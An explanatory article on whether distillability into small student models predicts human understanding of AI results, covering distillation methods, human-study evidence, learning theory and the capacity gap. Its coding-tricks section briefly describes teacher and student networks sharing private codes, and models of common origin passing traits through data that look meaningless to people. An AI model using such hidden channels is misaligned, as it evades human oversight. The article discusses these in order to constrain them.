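# Does distillability into smaller models predict what humans can understand from AI?

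## What distillation is, and what it would mean for people to understand an AI

In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small model, the student, to reproduce what a larger model, the teacher, does. They mostly do it to save money, since the student costs less to run and often keeps most of the teacher's accuracy. A given student learns some of the teacher's abilities quickly, some slowly and some hardly at all, and researchers can measure this by testing it on cases it has not seen. The distillability of an ability is how well the student learns it, and from how much training. It is an open question whether the things a small model can learn from a large one are roughly the things a person could learn, follow or check, or whether the two have little to do with each other.

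The answer has practical value because AI systems now produce results faster than people absorb them, most plainly in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Later that week, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They granted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, they wrote, a solution set off a long process of talks, discussion and simplification, which ideally ended in a textbook account that a graduate student could study. AI solutions often arrive in a rush, before anyone has written them up properly or isolated the new ideas.

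Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen replied that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed before, and pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one mathematician. On this view, a community can understand something that no single member understands.

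The direct way to find out which of an AI's results people can understand is to test people, but few researchers do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explaining AI systems. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported any kind of human study. Some of those studies had two or three domain experts as participants, and 13 papers did not give the number of participants.

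A large part of the reason is that even simple human experiments take time, money and ethics approval, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) noted in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They described a cheaper alternative, in which a researcher measures some formal property of a model as a proxy for how well people understand it. They thought this most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy. A student model could be a proxy of this kind, but hardly anyone has validated it.

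### How distillation works

A classifier, such as a network that names the object in a photograph, computes a raw score for each possible answer. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the scores, so the probabilities come out flatter. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a dog and computes the following (invented) logits:

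| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 98.17% | 66.5% |
| Cat | 4 | 1.80% | 24.5% |
| Car | 0 | 0.03% | 9.0% |

At $T=1$ the output is almost the same as the plain label "dog", but at $T=4$ it clearly shows that the teacher rates cat well above car. The full set of probabilities, when used to train a student, is called soft targets. Hinton called the information about the answers the teacher did not choose "dark knowledge", according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

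*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes what is now the standard procedure. The engineer runs the teacher on a set of inputs at a high temperature and records its probabilities. The student then processes the same inputs at the same temperature, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After training, the engineer sets the student's temperature back to 1.

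To move two distributions together, the algorithm needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher considers likely. (Hinton and colleagues wrote their version with cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so both push the student in the same direction.)

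A student could swap the teacher's logits for cat and car, giving 8 to dog, 0 to cat and 4 to car. The penalty based on the correct label alone does not reflect the swap, because the student gives dog 98.17%, exactly as the teacher does, and its penalty is only 0.018. The KL divergence does, at 0.071 when $T=1$ and 0.155 when $T=4$.

In practice engineers often combine the two penalties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form:

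$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

The second term is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct answer $y$ too low a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Typical values are 2 to 20 for $T$ and 0.5 to 0.9 for $\alpha$. As the temperature rises, the training signal from the soft targets weakens roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ is included to keep the label term from dominating. In the example, multiplying by $T^2$ turns the 0.155 into 2.48.

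At very high temperatures, if each model's logits (its raw scores) average zero, the gradient for each student logit $z_i$ is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's corresponding logit, $N$ is the number of possible answers and $T$ is the temperature. The student is then trained to copy the teacher's logits, including the very negative ones.

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The best temperature depended on the smaller network's size. Any temperature above 8 worked about equally well when it had 300 or more units in each of its two layers, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better when it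 had only 30 per layer.

Distillability depends on the student and the distillation recipe. Distillation may fail because the material is hard, but also because the student is too small or the temperature is badly chosen. It may even fail because the teacher is too good, since past some point a stronger teacher produces a worse student of fixed size (the capacity gap).

### Three channels from teacher to student

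The procedure above needs the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An engineer with full access to the teacher can record these probabilities and train a student on them, which is known as white-box distillation.

Most leading models are closed, however, and outsiders see only their text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training the student on this text instead. The most common version, according to *SODA* (2026), is ordinary fine-tuning. Engineers collect prompts $x$ and the teacher's responses $y$, and train the student to minimise $-\log q(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's text. The text may be bare answers, or it may include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working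 that many models write before a final answer. Training on text leaves out the probabilities of everything the teacher might have written but didn't. Its one advantage for comparisons with people is that they can read the same text the student trains on, whereas they don't learn from columns of probabilities.

In the third channel, researchers show a trace to a weaker model, without training it, and see whether the trace helps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off traces from 12 reasoning models at many points. They gave the partial traces to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and recorded how often these reached the right answer. Their main measure of "transfer utility" is the average over all the cut-off points. Across the 12 models, transfer utility had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39),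 so better reasoners did not generally write more useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh in transfer utility, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter variant, in which the reader model has to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace without the original problem. In one sample trace, a baker makes 36 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. Because the reader model isn't given the question, it can't ignore the trace and solve the problem independently.

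The third channel measures legibility, meaning how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, while distillability concerns the first two. The results could easily differ, because a small model might gain nothing from reading a single terse trace but learn perfectly well when trained on ten thousand in the same style. A person with an afternoon to study the traces is somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious which channel is the better comparison.

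### Three senses of understanding

"People can understand it" is no more precise than "the student learned it". Researchers have measured at least three different things as human understanding, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The most demanding form of understanding is learning to use the AI's knowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied the chess program AlphaZero and treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed to another agent, human or machine, and help it solve a task. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn, then had four grandmasters study example positions. The natural test, as for a student model, is to compare people's scores on new problems before and after the lesson.

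A second sense of understanding is being able to follow a given argument and check whether it is right, without being able to produce the next one. Researchers can measure this by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and recording how many errors they catch and how long they take. Roytburg and colleagues list varied definitions of legibility from earlier work, based on whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, whether a human can read and follow the text (with an AI judge in place of the human), or how people answered when asked if a trace was interpretable.

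The third is predicting what the model will do with new inputs. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can do this. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tests. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for an input and predicts how changing the input would affect the output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates. In the forward test, each participant studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. The difference between the two rounds measures the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between cases the model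 got right and cases it got wrong, so that a participant who knew nothing about the model couldn't score well by always giving the correct answer.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME, which lists the features that weighed most in a decision, raised it by 11 percentage points on tables of personal data. A method based on similar past cases raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. The other effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

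Many studies skip tests of this kind and ask people whether they understood. Suh and colleagues found that a lot of evaluations came down to a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to any of the three abilities. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions with and without its own explanations. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

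The objective measures can also disagree with each other. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that judged the meals' fat content correctly 75% of the time. One group had to predict the AI's verdict, and another had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help. The group predicting the AI's verdict preferred explanations that showed similar meals. The group judging the meals preferred a list of ingredients, yet noticed more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. The researchers concluded that results from the prediction task did not carry over to real decisions. Anyone using a result from a student model to predict human understanding therefore needs to specify which human ability they mean.

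Student models and people are also hard to compare because they are rarely taught the same way. Students mostly receive large numbers of labelled examples (MNIST has 60,000 training images), while people usually receive a few examples with an explanation. The first round of Hase and Bansal's test is a rare case of people working from labelled examples alone. After 16 examples, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on tabular data. If a student learns a concept and people don't, the cause may be the concept, or the student may have had several thousand times as many examples. Conversely, one good sentence of explanation might lead a person to a rule that a student never finds from labelled examples alone.

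### The proxy claim

Stated so that data could refute it, the claim that distillation predicts human comprehensibility looks like this. Take many items of one AI's knowledge: concepts, say, or proofs. Train a fixed student on each by a fixed recipe, and record whether it passes a test on unseen cases. Separately, test people on the same items, in one of the three senses. The claim is then that

$$P(\text{people succeed} \mid \text{student passes}) > P(\text{people succeed} \mid \text{student fails})$$

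by a margin large enough to act on. A single concept that both a student and some people managed to learn is therefore very weak evidence. There have to be failures as well, and they have to fall on the same items more often than chance would have it.

Two kinds of error are possible. A false positive is an item that the student learns and people do not. A false negative is one that people can learn and the student does not. An invented example shows how they add up. Suppose an AI has 200 concepts, of which people could learn 50, and the student's results come out as follows:

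| | People can learn it | People cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student passes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Student fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In this example, people can learn 25% of all the concepts, 40% of those the student passes, and 10% of those it fails. The student's results therefore help predict what people can learn, as claimed, though how useful that is depends on the purpose.

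The student is quite useful as a screen for someone deciding how to spend a few grandmasters' time. Without it, the grandmasters would have to study all 200 concepts to find the 50 good ones, or four for each success. With it, they study 100 and find 40, or two and a half per success. But the student is close to worthless for someone who wants assurance that people can understand what an AI is doing, because three of every five concepts it passes are false positives.

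Unless somebody tests people on at least a sample of the concepts the student failed, nobody will discover that people could learn 10 of them. The figures also depend heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all concepts that people can learn. If people could learn only 10 of the 200 concepts, and the student passed the same proportions as before (8 of the 10, and 76 of the other 190), then people could learn fewer than one in ten of the concepts it passed.

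One complication that the table leaves out is that a student may pass a test because of what it already knew. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this in simulation tests that used language models in place of people. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of another model's outputs from only the task description and the category names, with no examples or explanations. Always giving the correct answer would have matched 50% of those outputs. A student's result, whether the student is a model or a person, should therefore count only to the extent that it improves on what the same student could do before the lesson.

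Difficulty alone could also explain a match between small models and people. Both struggle with long proofs, so they tend to fail together whether or not they have anything deeper in common, and proof length can be measured without training a model. Roytburg and colleagues checked their transfer measure for this problem, and their ranking of the 12 models largely held when they removed the effect of length (the two rankings correlated at 0.73). A student model proposed as a stand-in for people needs to pass the same check, by predicting human success among items of similar length and difficulty.

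## What learning theory says about learners with different limits

The best theoretical reason to expect a small model to predict what people can understand is that both have to compress what they learn. A learner with limited memory can't keep every case it has seen, so it does better to store a short rule that reproduces them. Any such learner, whether a small network or a person, should therefore find a piece of an AI's knowledge easier to learn if a short rule underlies it.

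The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. This length depends on the programming language, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a theorem that limits the difference between any two languages to a constant that is the same for all data. The constant is roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. Data that are vastly simpler than other data in one language are therefore simpler in every language. If we think of small networks and human minds as two such languages, they should agree about what is simple, at least when the differences are large.

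### Do people find short rules easier?

Feldman (2000) tested this in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. A Boolean concept is a category defined by a logical rule over yes/no features. The items were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants first saw all the members and non-members of an invented species on one screen, for five seconds per item in the smaller group. They then saw every amoeba again in random order and classified each as a member or a non-member. The experiment covered 41 types of concept, each with three or four features, and had 215 participants.

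Feldman measured a concept's complexity by counting how many times features are mentioned in the shortest formula that defines it. "Small and dark, or small and light" shortens to "small", so its complexity is 1. "Small and dark, or large and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) had already ranked six of the concept types by difficulty, and Feldman's complexities for them, from easiest to hardest, were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. The hardest was a parity rule, under which an amoeba belongs to the species if an even number of its three features take a certain value.

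Complexity and a second factor together explained about half of the variation in people's accuracy. The second factor was whether the smaller or the larger set of amoebas was labeled "examples", and people did better when it was the smaller set. Feldman used this to explain an old finding that people learn "and" concepts more easily than "or" concepts, even though the formulas are equally long (also described in Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013). The choice of label makes no difference to an ordinary two-way classifier, because swapping the names of its two outputs leaves the learning problem unchanged. So even in this simple setting, part of what makes a concept hard for people does not affect a student model.

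Vigo (2006) raised a more basic problem in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*. Feldman had used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and Vigo found that some could be shortened further. With the new lengths, complexity no longer predicted the order of difficulty. For example, Feldman's formula for the third type, "not $a$ and not both $b$ and $c$, or $a$ and not $b$ and $c$", contains six mentions of variables. But "not $a$ and not $c$, or not $b$ and $c$" picks out the same objects with four. The third type therefore has the same complexity as the second, which people find easier.

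The lengths also depend on which logical words the formula may use. The parity rule needs ten mentions of features with "and", "or" and "not", but only three if the language includes "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both). The theorem about programming languages doesn't usefully limit this difference, because a translator between two languages could easily be longer than the concepts themselves. Eight bits are enough to specify any concept over three yes/no features, since there are only eight possible objects. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the shortest program can run, but neither a small model nor a person can compute indefinitely.

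Fass and Feldman (2002) went beyond Feldman's amoebas in *Categorization Under Complexity* and found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of two-dimensional categories, both regular and highly irregular. Vigo (2009) proposed a rival measure in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, based on how much of a category survives when one feature of its members changes. In his commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) considered Feldman's result important but asked how far it would generalise beyond Boolean concepts. It seems that people find compressible concepts easier, other things being equal, but nobody has settled which language they compress in. The case for using a student model as a proxy for people depends on the model compressing in a similar language.

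### Information that one observer can use and another can't

Classical information theory does not account for differences in observers' computing power. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute.

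They describe an observer by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of the prediction rules available to it. Let $X$ be the message and $Y$ the thing the observer wants to predict. The observer's remaining uncertainty after reading is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true answer after seeing the message. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which the message reduces the uncertainty:

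$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no message at all.

Suppose an army will attack at dawn or at dusk, with equal probability, and an encrypted message gives the time. Before reading it, every observer has one bit of uncertainty. An observer with the key can assign the true time a probability of 1, and so gets one usable bit from the message. An observer who can't break the code can do no better than 50/50 and gets zero bits. A third observer, who has partly broken the code and can be right 80% of the time, gets about 0.28 bits.

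Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to $\mathcal{V}$ can never increase the remaining uncertainty. So if people could use every prediction rule that a small model can, they could predict at least as well as the model from any message. But people can't hold thousands of numerical weights in their heads, and a small model may be unable to follow an instruction that any adult would understand. Neither set of rules contains the other, so the theorem gives no guarantee in either direction.

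The definition also concerns the best rule in the set, which a learner may fail to find from a given number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore treats usable information as depending on both a learner's expressiveness and its inductive biases (its built-in preferences among the rules that fit the data).

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) are among the few who have estimated usable information for both machines and people on the same texts. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, they studied more than six million product listings on Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing, then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the decisions with and without the text. Listings created after ChatGPT's release held 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, out of a possible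 increase of 0.355. For human readers the change was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014, so there may have been no change.

This is good evidence that text can become more informative to models without becoming more informative to people. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the machine figure concerns GPT-5-mini's choices, while the human figure concerns participants' ratings of how predictable their own choices were.

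### Structure that depends on the observer's budget

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but two datasets can be equally predictable while one of them takes far more learning. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of the learning itself, which they call epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity). They consider all the programs $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

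$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the program with the smallest total, the first term is the epiplexity, which is the structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that observer. The string 010101... has little of either. Random digits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program helps to predict them.

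In practice nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training networks. In their more rigorous method, a student trains on text sampled from a teacher, and they add up the KL divergence between teacher and student throughout training. This is close to measuring how much a student has to absorb during distillation.

They tried it on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries specifies the whole rule. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They mastered rule 15 almost immediately and made steady progress on rule 54, but they learned nothing on rule 30, whose output they could predict no better than random cells. All three rules are equally short to write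 down, and a person could work out the right answer for rule 30 by hand from its eight-entry table, in 3,072 cell updates.

A second experiment with rule 54 complicates the compression argument. One network predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the intermediate rows. With a small computing budget, the direct network did better, and it learned more structure as its budget grew, probably by learning how the moving patterns in the rows travel and collide. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because that network had found the simple rule and was just repeating it. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect more computing to reveal more structure in most natural data. Still, the example shows that a weaker learner's knowledge can take longer to describe than a stronger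 learner's and differ in kind, rather than being a simplified version of it.

It isn't obvious which of the two networks people resemble. Someone who reads the rule can apply it step by step, but someone who only watches the screen is more likely to notice moving shapes. People did this with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of these automata, and its fans gave the patterns names like "glider" and "gun".

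### When a network can be distilled cheaply

Neither of these measures deals directly with how hard it is to turn one given model into another. Boix-Adserà (2024) set out a theory of this in *Towards a theory of model distillation*. It starts from a source model $f$, such as a trained network, and a class $\mathcal{G}$ of permitted target models, such as small decision trees. The distiller receives $f$ itself, together with some sample inputs, and has to return a model $g$ from $\mathcal{G}$. The error of $g$ is the probability that it disagrees with $f$ on a new input:

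$$\mathrm{error}(g) = \Pr_{x}\big[g(x) \neq f(x)\big]$$

A class of source models is distillable into $\mathcal{G}$ if, for every model in the class and every distribution of inputs, the distilled model's error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from labelled examples. An ordinary PAC learner sees only the labels $f(x)$, while the distiller can inspect the network's weights and run it on any input. Most student models see only the labels, or little more.

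Access to the network can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn what it has learned. If the network has learned a function that depends on only $k$ of its $d$ yes/no inputs, a distiller can recover the function by running the network on chosen inputs, and the computation grows only modestly with $d$. Researchers conjecture that learning the same function from noisy labelled examples takes on the order of $d^k$ operations.

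Decision trees are harder to distill. A tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Extracting one from a network is computationally intractable in general if the distiller can only run the network. Boix-Adserà proves that extraction is efficient for trees that aren't too deep if the network encodes the tree's intermediate steps linearly, so that a weighted sum of its internal activations gives each step. In a test with 100 inputs, networks learned random trees five questions deep. With its largest search setting, the extraction algorithm recovered trees that agreed with the originals on 97% to 100% of inputs, after checking about 0.02% of the combinations an exhaustive search would try.

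Another theorem limits how much data distillation needs. If the target class can match every source model to any accuracy, then $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ sample inputs, rounded up, are enough. For an error of at most 1% ($\epsilon = 0.01$) with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), that is 300 inputs, however large the teacher is. This result is of little practical use, because the theorem gives no efficient method for finding the target model and assumes that a near-perfect copy exists. Engineers usually accept a less accurate student, and for that looser goal, no finite number of samples is enough in some cases.

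Boix-Adserà also suggests using distillation to define interpretability. If a distiller can efficiently convert every model in class $\mathcal{F}$ into one in class $\mathcal{G}$, then $\mathcal{F}$ should count as at least as interpretable as $\mathcal{G}$, since anyone given a model in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce the one in $\mathcal{G}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ converts efficiently into $\mathcal{G}$, and $\mathcal{G}$ into $\mathcal{H}$, then $\mathcal{F}$ also converts into $\mathcal{H}$.

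The proxy claim would need a chain of two steps. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be large teachers, $\mathcal{G}$ small students, and $\mathcal{H}$ rules that people can apply. Successful distillation gives the step from $\mathcal{F}$ to $\mathcal{G}$. Someone still has to get from $\mathcal{G}$ to $\mathcal{H}$, and a small neural network can be nearly as opaque as a big one. The argument is much stronger when the student is itself something people can read, such as a short decision tree.

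### A parity rule and a table of random numbers

Two invented examples show how far a student and a person can diverge, one in each direction.

Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a light that is on whenever an odd number of eight particular switches are on. The other 92 switches do nothing. Anyone who can count can learn this rule from one sentence and a list of the eight switches. But a student model that sees only random switch settings and the resulting state of the light has to find the right eight among about 186 billion possible combinations. Even knowing seven of them would give it only a 50% chance of predicting the light correctly. The student learns by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to its weights, each reducing the error a little. Here almost no small change reduces the error, so the student has little to guide it. Soft targets may not help either, because if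 the teacher is equally confident in all its answers, its probabilities contain no information beyond the labels.

The difficulty depends heavily on how the student gets its information. A distiller that can run the teacher on inputs of its choice could find the eight switches in 101 runs, one for a starting position and one for each switch flipped on its own. If the labels contain no errors, a program that already assumes a parity rule can solve for the switches by linear algebra, usually from little more than 100 examples. A reasoning trace that named the eight switches would presumably let an ordinary student succeed too.

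People aren't good at finding such rules from examples either. The hardest of the six classic concepts in Feldman's experiment was a parity rule with only three features. So the panel gives a false negative only if the student gets labels and the person gets the rule. If both got labels, both would fail, and the student's failure would correctly predict the person's. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated markets. A learner that sees only the simulated outcomes has a lot of structure to discover, but most of it can disappear once the learner has the simulator's code.

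The opposite case is a table that pairs each number from 1 to 10,000 with a random four-digit number. It contains about 133,000 bits, or 17 kilobytes. A network with a million 16-bit weights has about 120 times that much storage and can learn the table by going over it repeatedly. Almost no one could learn it, because it has no pattern and each pair has to be memorised separately.

Testing the student on unseen cases doesn't always reveal this kind of memorisation. It would for the plain table, since a student that had never seen the entry for 7,305 could only guess. But if each question instead asks for the sum of two entries, there are about 50 million possible questions. A very simple model, with one adjustable weight per entry, can work out all 10,000 values from about 100,000 random questions and then answer the remaining 49.9 million correctly. The model passes a fair test on unseen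 cases, but its knowledge is still of no use to a person without a computer, so better testing of the student can't catch this false positive.

Real knowledge mostly lies between these extremes. For example, a chess program's judgement of a position may combine a few principles that a person could state in a sentence with thousands of small numerical adjustments. A student could copy the adjustments but miss a principle, and we couldn't tell from its overall score which parts it had learned.

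### Coding tricks

So far the teacher has been a fixed source of information. When a teacher chooses its examples to suit a particular student, the two can share a code, which is another way for that student to succeed when no one else can.

Suppose a teacher and a student both have a numbered list of 1,000 concepts and a numbered list of 1,000 pictures. They agree that picture 417 stands for concept 417. The teacher shows one picture, the student looks up its number, and it identifies the concept perfectly every time. A third learner without the lists would get nothing from the lesson. Researchers who study the theory of teaching call such solutions coding tricks, although, according to Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, they have never agreed on a single definition. Nobody has to plan the trick. Milli and colleagues point out that if engineers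 train a teacher network and a student network together, the teacher could come to convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe, since training rewards only the student's success. (They went on to compare this with training the student first, and tested the resulting lessons on people.)

Theorists have proposed several constraints to rule these tricks out:

- The examples must be true of the concept. This forbids the giraffe. Trimbach and Littman (2019) adopt it in *Teaching with IMPACT*, following Zilles and colleagues (2011).
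- The student must still learn if someone adds more true examples to the teacher's selection (Goldman and Mathias, 1996). In the numbered-list code, a second picture would point to a second concept and confuse the student.
- The lesson must work for any ordering of the concepts or examples (Zilles and colleagues, 2011), so the teacher can't hide a message in the order.
- A student that can learn a set of concepts must also be able to learn systematically transformed versions of them (Ott and Stephan, 2002), which makes a code tailored to one list less useful.
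- The teacher and student must have incompatible sets of hypotheses (Angluin and Kriķis, 1997), so they can't simply number the same list.

Honest teaching can still achieve a lot under such rules. Trimbach and Littman studied a teacher that can only hide some of the random examples from the student in each of several rounds, and may not invent, relabel or reorder them. The student learns one simple piece per round and builds on it in the next. With this help, they argue, a student can efficiently learn several classes of functions, including Boolean formulas, that are unlearnable from random examples under standard cryptographic assumptions. A student may therefore fail because of the choice and order of its lessons, even when it is capable of learning the material.

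Trimbach and Littman also criticize knowledge distillation for relabelling, because the teacher's outputs replace the original labels. That worry is fair if the aim is to learn the truth about the world, but if the aim is to learn what the teacher knows, its outputs are correct by definition and the first constraint is satisfied automatically. In ordinary distillation, the teacher also finishes training before the student starts, so the two cannot develop a code together.

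A teacher and student may still share a code if they started as copies of the same network, and researchers have found that models with a common origin can pass on traits through data that look meaningless to people. The last constraint on the list suggests choosing a student whose architecture and starting weights differ from the teacher's. That removes one way of sharing a code, but two unrelated networks can still have tendencies in common that no person shares. The constraints rule out arbitrary codes between two learners, but none of them guarantees that a third learner would understand the lesson.

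## The capacity gap: when a stronger teacher produces a worse student

As a teacher becomes more accurate, a student of fixed size often improves for a while and then gets worse. This capacity gap shows that distillation doesn't simply move knowledge from one network into another. It matters for the proxy claim because a student that fails with one teacher may succeed at the same task with another.

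### How researchers found it

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, kept the student the same and changed the teacher. One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet image classifiers, whose names give the number of layers. The student was always a ResNet18.

| Teacher | Student's error | Change from having no teacher (points) | Teacher's own error |
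|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.24% | – | – |
| ResNet18 | 30.57% | +0.33 | 30.24% |
| ResNet34 | 30.79% | +0.55 | 26.70% |
| ResNet50 | 30.95% | +0.71 | 23.85% |

The best teacher produced the worst student, although the differences are small, and students did better with no teacher at all. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, distillation helped, but the benefit shrank when the teacher was too large. One student had an error of about 8.8% without a teacher, 7.6% with a medium-sized teacher and 8.0% with the largest.

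Cho and Hariharan counted how often student and teacher disagreed, to check whether the student was copying the large teacher well without becoming more accurate. One CIFAR-10 student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 4.05% of test images and with its largest on 4.81%, so it copied the larger teacher less well. They concluded that the student was too small to represent what the large teacher had learned.

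Another possible cause is that large teachers are very confident, which could make their soft targets little better than plain labels, though raising the temperature to 20 didn't remove the effect on ImageNet. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger teachers give the wrong answers more similar probabilities, even though teachers of all sizes largely agree about which categories resemble each other. Making those probabilities more distinct helped the larger teachers produce better students. So at least part of the gap can come from how a teacher's knowledge is expressed in its probabilities, even when the knowledge itself is much the same.

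Cho and Hariharan's own remedy was to stop training the teacher early. A ResNet50 stopped after 35 passes through the data had an error of 27.01% instead of 23.85%, yet its student's error fell from 29.35% to 29.05%. (Both students did better than those in the table because Cho and Hariharan also stopped the distillation partway and finished training on the labels alone.)

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, found the same rise and fall with a student of two convolutional layers and teachers of four to ten. They suggested that as a teacher grows, it becomes more accurate, which helps the student, but its soft targets become less soft and it computes a function that the student may be unable to copy. The gain in accuracy outweighs the other two effects at first, but they outweigh it as the teacher keeps growing.

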